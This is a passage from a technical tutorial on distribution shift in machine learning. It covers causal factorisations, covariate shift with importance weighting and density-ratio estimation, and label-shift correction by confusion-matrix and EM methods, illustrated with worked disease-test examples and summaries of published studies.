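Doctors often predict a disease from its causes and its effects together. von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, divide the inputs into causes such as smoking, written X_C, and effects such as symptoms and test results, written X_E. The causal factorisation is then P(X_C) P(Y|X_C) P(X_E|X_C,Y). For given inputs, the probability of each label is proportional to the product of the last two factors:

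P(Y | X_C, X_E) ∝ P(Y|X_C) P(X_E|X_C,Y).

P(Y | X_C, X_E) does not depend on P(X_C), so a change in the distribution of the causes alone is a covariate shift. A change in either of the other two factors will usually change P(Y | X_C, X_E).

Suppose that a third of people smoke, and that 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the disease, so that 20% of people have it overall, as in the earlier example. If the share of smokers doubles, 30% of people will have the disease. The probability of disease after a positive test is still 0.86 for a smoker and 0.50 for a non-smoker, so the change is a covariate shift for a model that uses both smoking status and the test result. For a model that uses only the test result, it is a label shift, because the probability of disease after a positive test rises from 0.69 to 0.79.

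In this setting, von Kügelgen and colleagues find that unlabelled data can inform the prediction only through P(X_E|X_C). For instance, if a symptom is present almost exactly when the disease is, learning to predict the symptom from smoking is nearly the same as learning to predict the disease from smoking, and it requires no labels.

A hidden common cause can make both factors change together. Suppose richer districts have fewer sick people and can afford more accurate tests. Then P(Y) and P(X|Y) will both differ between rich and poor districts, although neither difference causes the other. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) presents an algorithm that looks for hidden common causes by estimating the parameters of two mechanisms in each of several environments and testing whether those parameters vary independently. Dependence is evidence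 against the assumption of no hidden common causes, but a test with few environments could easily miss it.

Mechanisms may also be linked directly. Jin and colleagues mention a teacher who adjusts her questions to the student, so the distribution of questions depends on how the student answers. Lange and Kording object more generally that it is not always possible to intervene on one mechanism without affecting others, and that similar objects have similar causal properties. For example, someone who has learned how cups behave already knows a good deal about how bowls behave.

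Selection can change both causal factors without changing the disease or the test. Doctors usually send a skin lesion for biopsy only if it looks suspicious. Because selection depends on the image, the probability of cancer for a given image is the same in the biopsy data as among all patients. This is a covariate shift in an anticausal problem, as with the clinic that selected patients by test result.

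If selection depends on both the input and the label, it can create misleading associations. Suppose that a hospital archive discards only the records of healthy people with negative tests, who make up 72% of the population in the earlier table. Every remaining patient with a negative test is sick, so a model trained on the archive would learn that a negative result always means disease. All four factors have changed, even though the disease and the test have not.

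### Inferring causal direction from shifts

If the principle holds, data from several domains can show which of two variables is the cause, which data from a single domain cannot do. Perry and colleagues assume that only some of the causal factors change between domains. With two variables, a single change in the causal factorisation appears as two changes in the other, so the factorisation with fewer changes follows the causal direction. In the label-shift example, only P(Y) changes in the factorisation P(Y)P(X|Y), while both factors change in P(X)P(Y|X). This correctly suggests that the disease causes the test result.

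Perry and colleagues extend this to larger graphs. For each candidate graph, their method counts how often each variable's distribution, given its supposed causes, differs between pairs of domains, and it selects the graph with the lowest count. They also derive a lower bound on the probability that only the true graph has the lowest count. With two variables and 20 domains, the bound is about 0.89 if each causal factor differs between half of all pairs of domains. If each differs between 90% of pairs, the bound falls to about 0.22, because only one factor has changed in fewer of the pairs.

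Perry and colleagues tried the method on measurements of 11 proteins in cells under nine experimental conditions. Most of the inferred directions matched an accepted network, and the mismatches involved proteins that may influence each other in cycles or whose direction of influence is disputed. They acknowledge that the assumption of few changes is hard to verify. They also require any hidden common causes to stay fixed within each domain.

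If both causal factors change, counting no longer helps, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, show that the direction may still be recoverable. They look for the factorisation whose factors change independently of each other. Consider four clinics that combine two disease rates with two levels of test sensitivity, while the false alarm rate stays at 10%:

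| Clinic | P(Y=1) | P(X=1\|Y=1) | P(X=1) | P(Y=1\|X=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The disease rate and the sensitivity vary independently, since each rate occurs with each sensitivity. The share of positive tests and the probability of disease after a positive test rise together across clinics, which is evidence against the test result being the cause. Four clinics are enough for an illustration, but a statistical test would need many more domains, or data that change over time.

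*On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) proves that three domains can be enough to identify an entire causal graph. The proof assumes that each variable is a function of its causes and some Gaussian noise. The functions, which may be nonlinear, stay the same across domains, while the variance of the noise changes. The proof compares the curvature of the log probability density at a single point in each domain. Each domain after the first gives an equation that the true functions must satisfy, and two such equations generally leave only one possible graph.

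Perry and colleagues require some causal factors to stay the same, but this theorem requires the noise in every variable to change in both additional domains. P(E|C) therefore changes too, even though the function linking cause and effect does not. The theorem also assumes no hidden common causes.

All of these methods can fail if the domains differ through selection. If we counted changes for the clinic that selected patients by test result, we would wrongly conclude that the test result causes the disease. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that methods for unknown interventions need assumptions that separate changes in mechanisms from changes in selection or confounding. For the clinic, we would have to know how it chose its patients.

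## Covariate shift: the inputs change and the labelling rule does not

In a pure covariate shift, P(Y|X) is the same in the source and the target, but a model can still do worse in the target. One possible reason is that the target contains more of the inputs whose labels are hard to predict, as at the clinic that selected patients by test result. Retraining on the same inputs cannot fix that. The model may also be wrong about P(Y|X) for inputs that hardly mattered in the source, and this can often be corrected.

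### Fitting a line to a curve

Suppose y = x² in both domains, and x is always 0, 1 or 2. The model is the straight line that minimises the average squared error. No line passes through all three points, so the best one depends on how often each input occurs.

| Input x | True y | Source probability | Target probability | Best line for source | Best line for target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
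| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 3.05 | 3.79 |

The best-fitting line for the source has a slope of 1.63. It fits well at 0, where the source has plenty of data, and badly at 2, where the source has little. Its average squared error is 0.19 in the source but 0.49 in the target. The best-fitting line for the target has a slope of 2.37 and an average squared error of 0.19 in the target.

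A model is well specified if some choice of its parameters reproduces the true P(Y|X), and misspecified otherwise. Adding an x² term would make this model well specified, and with unlimited data it would then learn y = x² in either domain. Tian (2024) gives a short proof for models trained on the logarithmic loss. At any input, a model's average loss exceeds that of the true P(Y|X) by the KL divergence between the two, which is never negative, so the true P(Y|X) has the lowest average loss at every input, however often each input occurs.

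The source data must still be enough to identify the true rule. If x were never 2 in the source, infinitely many curves with an x² term would fit the points at 0 and 1 exactly but give different values at 2. If the true rule were a straight line, inputs 0 and 1 would be enough to recover it.

Flexible models can come close to this ideal. In *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation*, Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on MNIST with all digits equally common, then tested it with digit shares ranging from 5% to 20%. It reached 99% accuracy without any correction.

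### Weighting the source to imitate the target

The correction for a misspecified model follows from the density ratio. A model's risk is its average loss over a whole domain. For a model f and a loss L, the target risk is

R_t(f) = Σ P_t(x,y) L(f(x),y) = Σ P_s(x,y) w(x,y) L(f(x),y).

The second sum only multiplies and divides each term by P_s(x,y). Under covariate shift, w(x,y) equals P_t(x)/P_s(x), so

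R_t(f) = source average of [P_t(x)/P_s(x)] L(f(x),y).

The target risk is now a weighted average over labelled source data, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Estimating it requires no target labels, but every input that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. Training a model to minimise this weighted average is called importance weighting.

In the example, the weights are 0.1/0.45 = 0.22 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 0.45/0.1 = 4.5 for input 2. A source sample of 45, 45 and 10 cases then counts as 10, 45 and 45, which are the target's proportions. The fitted slope is 2.37.

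The same weights can be used to evaluate a model without target labels. Weighting the source line's squared errors gives 0.49, which is its true error in the target. Importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007, uses this weighted error to choose between models.

### The cost of unequal weights

After weighting, the 10 cases at input 2 carry 45% of the total weight, so any noise in their labels has a large effect on the line. The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average, if the noise is the same everywhere:

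(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / 249.7 ≈ 40.

The 100 weighted cases carry about as much information as 40 equally weighted ones. In a large sample, the effective fraction of the cases is 1/(1 + Var(w)), where Var(w) is the variance of the weights in the source. Lemberger and Panico bound how far the target risk can exceed the weighted source average, and their bound grows with the square root of 1 + Var(w). They also calculate the variance when the source and target are both normal distributions. It is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's.

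A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 all weights are equal, and with λ = 1 they are the full density ratios.

| λ | Weights for inputs 0, 1 and 2 | Slope | Target error with unlimited data | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.63 | 0.49 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.47, 1, 2.12 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.22, 1, 4.5 | 2.37 | 0.19 | 40% |

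Here the square root of the density ratio removes most of the avoidable error at much less cost in effective data.

### When weighting helps

Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that, as the sample grows without limit, the density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model and equal weights are best for a well-specified one. For moderate samples the best choice lies in between, and Shimodaira selected it with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

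Both effects appear in the example once the labels contain noise. If the true rule is a line and the noise has variance σ², the expected target error with n source cases exceeds its minimum by about 3.1σ²/n without weights and 4.7σ²/n with them. Weighting increases the excess by about half, and there is no bias for it to correct. If the true rule is x² and the noise variance is 10, weighting removes a bias, but the unweighted line still has a lower expected target error until the source has roughly 50 cases.

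In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extended the result for well-specified models to finite samples and to every possible method. They proved that, for a broad class of models with a fixed number of parameters, no method improves on unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For misspecified models, they proved that weighting is optimal in certain worst cases if the density ratio is bounded.

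Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is increasingly the relevant one, because large models can represent almost any rule. This argument is incomplete, because such a flexible model may need far more data to find the right rule, and the theorem covers only a fixed number of parameters. They themselves cite work by Ma and colleagues on more flexible kernel methods, for which unweighted fitting can be provably suboptimal.

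Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, tested compromises between unweighted and fully weighted fitting. They simulated data from a rule with cubic terms and an interaction, and fitted a linear model to 50 to 200 source cases. Unweighted fitting did particularly well when the sample was small and the noise large, and stronger weighting did relatively better as the noise fell. Their own method fits the model with the weights raised to a range of powers λ and averages the results, using a criterion that needs no target labels to set how much each fit contributes to the average.

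They also predicted birth weights in the United States, using 2016 records as the source and 2024 records as the target. The table shows how much each method's mean squared error exceeded that of the best method in each trial, in units of 0.01 kg².

| Source cases | No weights | Full weights | Average over powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

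Full weighting was worse than no weighting at every sample size, although the differences were small. The comparison cannot show whether the relation between the inputs and birth weight stayed the same over those eight years, as covariate shift requires.

### Estimating the density ratio

In practice, P_t(x)/P_s(x) is unknown. Estimating the ratio directly is usually safer than estimating both input distributions and dividing. Lemberger and Panico warn that, with division, a small error in the denominator can produce a huge error in the ratio.

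A simple way to estimate the density ratio is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. By Bayes' rule, if the training pool contains equal numbers of each, the odds that an input came from the target equal the density ratio. With 1,000 inputs from each domain in the example, input 2 occurs 100 times in the source and 450 times in the target. A good classifier gives it a probability of 450/550 = 0.82 of being a target input, or odds of 4.5. If the pool is unbalanced, the density ratio is the odds multiplied by the number of source inputs and divided by the number of target inputs.

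Kernel mean matching finds weights without a classifier, by making the averages of many functions of the inputs similar in the weighted source data and the target data. Lemberger and Panico report an experiment with 699 descriptions of breast tumours, in which researchers deliberately biased the selection of training cases. The weights reduced errors most for heavily simplified classifiers and somewhat for the most flexible ones, but slightly increased errors for those in between. The result for heavily simplified classifiers fits the theory, but the others do not follow a simple rule that more flexible models gain less.

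Many theoretical results assume that the density ratio has an upper limit. Even two normal distributions with the same variance but different means violate this assumption, because the ratio grows without limit in one tail. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimates for such cases.

The ratio also reflects changes in inputs that have nothing to do with the label. If a hospital's new patients differ in postcode as well as in symptoms, the weights vary with postcode too, and the effective sample shrinks for no benefit. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, calculated the effect on the excess risk in a model with independent inputs, only one of which affects the label. Each irrelevant input that shifts multiplies the leading term of the excess risk by 1 + τ²/3, where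 τ measures the size of its shift. With ten such inputs and τ = 0.5, the excess risk is about 2.2 times as large, even though the weights are accurate.

Jiao and colleagues therefore train a network to compress the inputs into a few features that predict the label, and then estimate the density ratio of those features. This averages out the irrelevant variation. On six data sets, their method was more accurate than three variants. On one of these data sets, a simulated set of two interlocking crescents, it reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the same features without weights and 82% with weights based on the original inputs.

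In tests on object photographs from four collections, Jiao and colleagues' method beat ordinary training on all four targets when the networks started from random values. When the networks were first trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, ordinary training did better on three of the four, scoring 95.8% against 85.9% on images from Amazon, for example. This pretraining may have supplied features that worked in every collection. Jiao and colleagues also acknowledge that the differences between these collections may not be covariate shifts.

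### Networks that fit every training case

Importance weights change which errors a model makes, so they have little effect on a network that makes no errors on its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the networks classified about the same share of images as dogs under most of the weights. L2 regularisation (which penalises large parameters) and batch normalisation (which rescales signals inside the network) restored part of the effect, but dropout (which switches off random units during training) did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments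 and reached broadly the same conclusion.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical explanation of why weights do not change the boundary that a linear classifier eventually reaches when it can separate the classes perfectly. Ordinary training on the cross-entropy loss gradually moves the boundary to the position with the widest gap on either side. Giving a case a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies of a point do not change the gap.

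Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a similar result for squared error, in linear models with more parameters than training cases and in very wide networks. In the linear case, every training step moves the parameters by some combination of the training inputs, and only one point reachable in this way fits all the cases. Training therefore ends at that point whatever the case weights are, even if they change during training. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

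Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) showed in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the effect of weighting also depends on the loss. When a model classifies a case correctly with margin z, the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−z). Multiplying this loss by a weight w is equivalent to reducing z by ln w, which becomes negligible as the margins grow during training. Wang and colleagues instead used a loss that falls like 1/z. A weight then divides the margin by w, so it still has an effect when the margin is large. In experiments with images, the new loss improved accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. However, their theory recommends the cube of the usual weight in one setting, so the density ratio is no longer necessarily the right choice.

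Byrd and Lipton weighted cases by class, and Wang and colleagues' theory also concerns label shift. It is more serious for weights to lose their effect under label shift, because P(Y|X) changes and even a network that has learned the source perfectly needs correction, whereas under covariate shift that network is already right. Weights could still help under covariate shift for inputs that are rare in the source but common in the target, but they also reduce the effective sample size most in that case.

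### Domains with no inputs in common

*Distribution shift* (Wong, 2022) gives the change from clip art to real photographs or paintings as an example of covariate shift. Siry and colleagues object that the concept is "often meaningless" for such pairs of domains. Their example is MNIST and SVHN (a collection of photographed house numbers), which have no images in common.

If the source contains only photographs and the target only cartoons, P_s(Y|X) is undefined for cartoons. The requirement that P(Y|X) be the same in both domains then applies to no input, so every labelling of the cartoons satisfies it, including one in which every cat is labelled a dog. Importance weighting also fails, because every source photograph has a weight of zero, which makes the weighted loss zero for every model. If a classifier can distinguish new source inputs from new target inputs almost perfectly, the domains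 may be close to this situation.

One reply is to assume covariate shift in a representation, meaning a set of features φ(X) computed from the input. Cartoons and photographs share no exact pixel patterns, but both can have pointed ears and whiskers. In *Hidden Covariate Shift*, Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2019) assume that some φ makes P(Y|φ(X)) equal in the two domains. Their method estimates the density ratio of the features, uses it to train a classifier on weighted source data, and labels the target inputs with that classifier. It then adjusts φ until the weighted source pairs of features and labels match the target pairs, and repeats.

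Because the features can now overlap, the assumption that both domains share a labelling rule is no longer vacuous. But the target labels in the last step are the method's own guesses, so a good match does not confirm that those labels are right. Siry and colleagues point out that a network can place target images of one class among source images of another. Methods that match the two domains' representations can make this worse.

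If some target labels are available, we can check whether the features line up correctly. Siry and colleagues gave each target image the most common label among the 50 source images closest to it in a network's feature space. With SVHN as the source and MNIST as the target, this label was correct 56% of the time for a network trained only on SVHN and 84% for one trained first on ImageNet. With MNIST as the source and SVHN as the target, the figures were 6% and 23%. A network trained on plain handwritten digits evidently learns too little about the varied fonts and colours of house numbers.

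It can therefore be better to add variation to the source data. When Siry and colleagues randomly recoloured the MNIST digits and their backgrounds, a pretrained network that also matched the two domains' representations improved from 15% to 60% accuracy on SVHN. This works only if the changes leave the labels correct and resemble the real difference between the domains.

Siry and colleagues also built a case in which pretraining hurts accuracy. They greyed out one of ten pixels in each photograph and used its position as the label. In the source, the position always corresponded to the type of object shown, so either clue predicted the label. In the target, the two were unrelated. A network trained from scratch relied on the pixel and was right 95% of the time in the target, while a pretrained network, already sensitive to objects, did worse. Unlabelled target images would show that the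 two clues were no longer related, but not which one still determined the label.

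## Label shift: the class frequencies change and the classes look the same

A classifier that has learned the source's P(Y|X) exactly still needs correction under label shift, though not under covariate shift. The correction is simple arithmetic if the new class frequencies are known, and unlabelled target data are often enough to estimate them.

### Correcting the probabilities

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), derive the correction by applying Bayes' rule in each domain:

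P_s(x|y) = P_s(y|x) P_s(x) / P_s(y)

P_t(x|y) = P_t(y|x) P_t(x) / P_t(y).

Under label shift the left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for P_t(y|x) gives

P_t(y|x) = P_s(y|x) × [P_t(y)/P_s(y)] × [P_s(x)/P_t(x)].

The last ratio is the same for every label, so we can replace it with whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Writing r(y) for P_t(y)/P_s(y), the correction is

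P_t(y|x) = P_s(y|x) r(y) / Σ_k P_s(k|x) r(k).

In the disease example, the share of sick people rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so r is 2.5 for the sick and 0.625 for the healthy. After a positive test, the source probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 become 0.69 × 2.5 = 1.73 and 0.31 × 0.625 = 0.19. Dividing each by their sum gives target probabilities of 0.90 for sick and 0.10 for healthy.

The correction often changes the probabilities without changing the best prediction. For this test, the best rule is to predict disease after a positive result and health after a negative one whenever between 10% and 90% of people are sick. If only 5% are sick, the probability of disease after a positive test is 0.32, so the best rule is to predict health for everyone. This lowers the error rate from 10% to 5%.

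Larger corrections are common in medicine because researchers running case-control studies often recruit, for example, equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A classifier trained on such data would give a 0.90 probability of disease after a positive test, but in a population where 1% of people are sick, the correct probability is 0.08. Saerens and colleagues point out that the class-conditional distributions stay the same if the researchers select people only by disease status, not by their measurements.

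One can also retrain the classifier, weighting each source case by r(y). But these weights can lose their effect on a network that fits every training case. Correcting the outputs avoids this problem.

### Estimating the frequencies from predictions

If the class-conditional distributions have not changed, the target's input distribution must be a mixture of them:

P_t(x) = Σ_y P(x|y) P_t(y).

Unlabelled target data provide the left-hand side, and labelled source data provide P(x|y). Only the label distribution P_t(y) is unknown. Suppose that half the tests in the target are positive, and let p be the share of sick people. Then

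0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5,

so 0.8p = 0.4 and p = 0.5. If 34% of the tests were positive, p would be 0.3. Work on this problem goes back at least to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck, according to Tasche.

For an X-ray or a photograph, P(x|y) is far too complicated to estimate directly. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, therefore replace the input with a classifier's prediction. A prediction depends only on the input, so if the inputs of each class have the same distribution as before, the predictions for that class do too. Their method has five steps:

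1. Split the labelled source data in two and train a classifier on one half.
2. On the other half, record how often each combination of predicted label ŷ and true label y occurs. This table is the confusion matrix, C(ŷ,y).
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled target inputs and record the share of each prediction, μ(ŷ).
4. Find the ratios r(y) that satisfy Σ_y C(ŷ,y) r(y) = μ(ŷ) for every predicted label.
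5. Multiply each r(y) by P_s(y) to obtain P_t(y).

If the disease test serves as the classifier, the source table is the confusion matrix, and the equations are

0.18 r(1) + 0.08 r(0) = 0.5

0.02 r(1) + 0.72 r(0) = 0.5.

The solution is r(1) = 2.5 and r(0) = 0.625, as before.

The classifier does not have to be unbiased or accurate, because the confusion matrix accounts for its errors. Lipton and colleagues imagine a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, and for months it flags about that share of patients, but one January it flags 5%. If the program detects 60% of cases, and its false alarms in the source data exactly equaled the cases it missed, then solving the equations gives a true January rate of 8.3%, so counting the flagged patients would underestimate the number of sick patients by about two-fifths.

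A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 target tests, half of them positive, the share of positive results has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. To estimate the share of sick people, we divide by the sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. This difference is 0.8 for the disease test, so the estimate has a standard error of 2 points. For a test with a sensitivity of 55% and a false alarm rate of 45%, the standard error would be 16 points, even if we knew both rates exactly.

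Sampling error can also produce a negative ratio for a class that is rare in the target. Lipton and colleagues set such ratios to zero before retraining, because a negative weight would make mistakes on that class lower the training loss. Their error bound grows with the size of the true ratios, so they recommend training on equal numbers from each class if the developer can choose the class proportions and knows nothing about the target.

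### Estimating the frequencies by repeated correction

Saerens and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities instead of its predictions. Their method is an example of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when some of the data, here the target labels, are missing:

1. Take the source label distribution as a first guess.
2. Correct the classifier's probabilities for every target input, with the current guess in place of P_t(y).
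3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target inputs. The result is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

With half the tests positive, the disease example runs as follows:

| Round | Current guess for share sick | Probability after a positive test | Probability after a negative test | New guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
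| 3 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The first round averages the uncorrected probabilities and gives 0.36. This would be the right answer if the change were a covariate shift, and Tasche describes the average as an estimator for that case. The later rounds give different estimates because the method assumes label shift.

No round can make the observed target inputs less likely under the mixture. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might still stop at a local maximum that isn't the global one. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, note that the log likelihood is concave in the ratios r(y), so every local maximum is also a global one.

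### When the data determine the answer

Both methods require every class in the target to occur in the source. If the source has only cats and dogs but the target also has foxes, both methods will count the foxes as cats or dogs.

The class-conditional distributions must also be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The earlier example of diseases A and B breaks this condition, because the test results for B are an even mixture of those for A and those for healthy people. Garg and colleagues prove that linear independence guarantees a unique answer, and that without it some cases have more than one.

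A test with two possible results cannot determine the frequencies of three classes. There are three unknowns but only two equations, one from the test and one from the requirement that the frequencies sum to 1. Adding a second test that responds mainly to disease B would solve the problem by supplying a third equation.

If a classifier never predicts a rare class, one row of the confusion matrix is zero and the equations have no unique solution, even if the inputs contain enough information to distinguish that class from the others. Lipton and colleagues suggest averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its predictions, since the probability of the rare class may still be higher for its true members. Another option is to merge the classes that the classifier cannot separate. Their individual frequencies then can't be estimated, but the estimates for the rest can still be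 accurate.

### A partial test of the assumption

The mixture condition can also rule out label shift without target labels. Under label shift, the share of positive results on the disease test must lie between 10%, if nobody is sick, and 90%, if everybody is. If 95% of the tests came back positive, the equation would put the share of sick people at 106%. Unless sampling error explained the excess, the test would have to be behaving differently for the sick, the healthy or both.

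Inputs with more possible values allow a stricter check for label shift. Suppose the medical test also gives inconclusive results for 10% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. Under label shift, the share of inconclusive results stays at 10% however many people are sick, so a rise to 30% rules out a pure label shift. Tasche gives a similar example with numerical inputs. If the inputs in each of N classes are normally distributed, no mixture of the classes can exactly match a target distribution with N + 1 peaks.

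The EM method still returns an answer in such cases, the mixture closest to the target inputs in KL divergence, so it is worth checking how close that mixture is. Lipton and colleagues propose weighting the source cases by the estimated r(y) and comparing their inputs with the target inputs, as kernel mean matching does. Under label shift, the differences should be no larger than sampling error and the error in r(y) would produce.

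Passing the statistical test does not establish label shift. Data from the clinic that selected patients by their medical test results would pass easily, because a label shift can produce the same share of positive results.

### Calibration and the choice of method

Unlike the confusion-matrix method, EM needs a calibrated classifier, meaning one whose probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of the source cases given a 70% chance of disease, for example, 70% should have it. Neural networks are often overconfident, which can lead EM to estimate a shift that has not happened. Suppose the classifier in the disease example gave probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01 instead of 0.69 and 0.03, and nothing had changed, so 26% of tests were still positive. EM would then estimate that 26% of people are sick instead of 20%, and more data would not correct the error. The confusion-matrix method would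 still give 20%.

Saerens and colleagues nevertheless found EM more accurate overall in their 2002 experiments. For each of three medical data sets, they trained 100 small neural networks on 50 cases from each of two classes and applied them to targets in which the first class made up 20% of cases. The table shows the averages for each data set, in per cent.

| | Diabetes | Breast cancer | Liver disorders |
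|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share, EM | 24.8 | 18.0 | 24.6 |
| Estimated share, confusion matrix | 31.3 | 26.2 | 21.5 |
| Accuracy, uncorrected | 67.4 | 91.3 | 68.0 |
| Accuracy after EM | 76.3 | 92.0 | 75.7 |
| Accuracy after confusion matrix | 74.4 | 92.1 | 75.5 |
| Accuracy with the true share | 78.3 | 92.6 | 79.1 |

Both corrections raised accuracy on every data set, by as much as 9 points. The comparison between them was not quite fair, because Saerens and colleagues computed the confusion matrix on the training data. A classifier looks more accurate there than it is, so the confusion-matrix method corrects too little for its errors. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by computing the matrix on a half of the source data that was not used for training.

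Correcting for a shift that has not occurred can slightly reduce accuracy, so Saerens and colleagues first test whether the target inputs are significantly more likely under the estimated target class frequencies than under the source frequencies. In a simulation with equal class frequencies in the source, the test detected a change in all ten runs at each of eight other frequencies, from 10% to 90%, and gave no false alarms in ten runs without a change. Both the test and the frequency estimates assume that any shift is label shift.

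Garg and colleagues compared the methods more thoroughly in 2020, using held-out data for the confusion matrices. They tested the methods on a simulated mixture of two normal distributions, the MNIST digits, and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The source classes were equally common, and the target frequencies ranged from nearly equal to very unequal, with 100 simulated data sets at each setting. For the images, they calibrated the network on held-out source data by rescaling its scores and adding an adjustment for each class. The likelihood method that EM implements then had the lowest error throughout. Its mean squared error in r(y) was a tenth to a half that of the confusion-matrix method, depending on the size of the shift.

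Garg and colleagues looked for the reason by giving the likelihood method only the predicted label for each input, together with the probabilities of the true labels from the confusion matrix. Its advantage then disappeared. The method had done better because it uses how confident each prediction is, whereas the confusion matrix counts confident and doubtful predictions alike. The disease example has only two possible inputs, so reducing each one to a predicted label loses no information and the two methods agree.

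They also proved that the error of the likelihood method has two parts. One shrinks with the square root of the number of target cases, and the other depends on how badly calibrated the classifier is. This fits an earlier finding they cite, by Alexandari and colleagues, that the likelihood method does worse than the confusion matrix if the network isn't calibrated first. With a few hundred labelled source cases to spare for calibration, the likelihood method is usually the better choice. Without them, both methods are hard to use, because the confusion matrix also requires held-out labels.

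*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a newer method meant to depend less on good calibration. The method first counts the predicted labels of the target inputs the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each one's probabilities with the current count, and adds its most probable label to the count. A final pass applies the resulting frequencies to all inputs and counts the labels again. Because the method counts only the most probable label for each input, the exact probabilities can be somewhat wrong. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it consistently beat EM under several kinds of calibration and sizes of shift.

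These conditions are favourable because modern classifiers rarely make mistakes on either data set. Counting labels works less well when classes overlap. In the source domain of the disease example, the final pass would give every positive test the same label, so the method would estimate the share of sick people as either 26% or zero, when the true share is 20%. Zhang and colleagues state that their method assumes a reasonably accurate classifier.

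### Classes that also drift

All these experiments kept P(X|Y) exactly fixed, which rarely happens outside a simulation. During the COVID-19 epidemic, for example, the share of positive cases changed, but so did treatment, the age of infected people and the virus itself. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), which gives this example, uses the term "relaxed label shift" for problems where the class frequencies can change arbitrarily but each class changes only a little.

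RLSbench combines 14 data sets, including photographs, satellite images, tumour slides from different hospitals, online comments and hospital records. Each contains domains in which the classes look somewhat different, and together they give 56 pairs of source and target. Garg and colleagues then resampled the target data to change the class frequencies by varying amounts, which produced 560 pairs. They used these pairs to test 13 methods that adapt a model with unlabelled target data, training more than 30,000 models.

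The adaptation methods often did better than a model trained only on the source when the class frequencies stayed the same, but nearly all of them did worse than that model on the image data when the frequencies changed severely. Many of these methods train the network to represent the source and target similarly, or train it on its own predictions for the target. Both approaches can fail if the classes have different proportions in the two domains.

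Garg and colleagues added two corrections to the existing methods. During training, they sampled equal numbers of examples from each class, using the model's own predictions as labels for the target data. After training, they estimated the target's label distribution with the methods for pure label shift and used it to correct the model's probabilities. When the class frequencies changed a lot, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. When the frequencies did not change, they changed accuracy by less than half a point.

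The estimators were therefore useful even though their main assumption was false. However, the drift within each class came from existing benchmarks, and Garg and colleagues found that the quality of the estimates depended on the kind of drift. Accuracy was also lower than it would have been with the true label distribution. No adaptation method was best everywhere. For text, the best overall choice was a model trained only on the source, with its probabilities corrected afterward.

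### Frequencies that change within groups, and numerical labels

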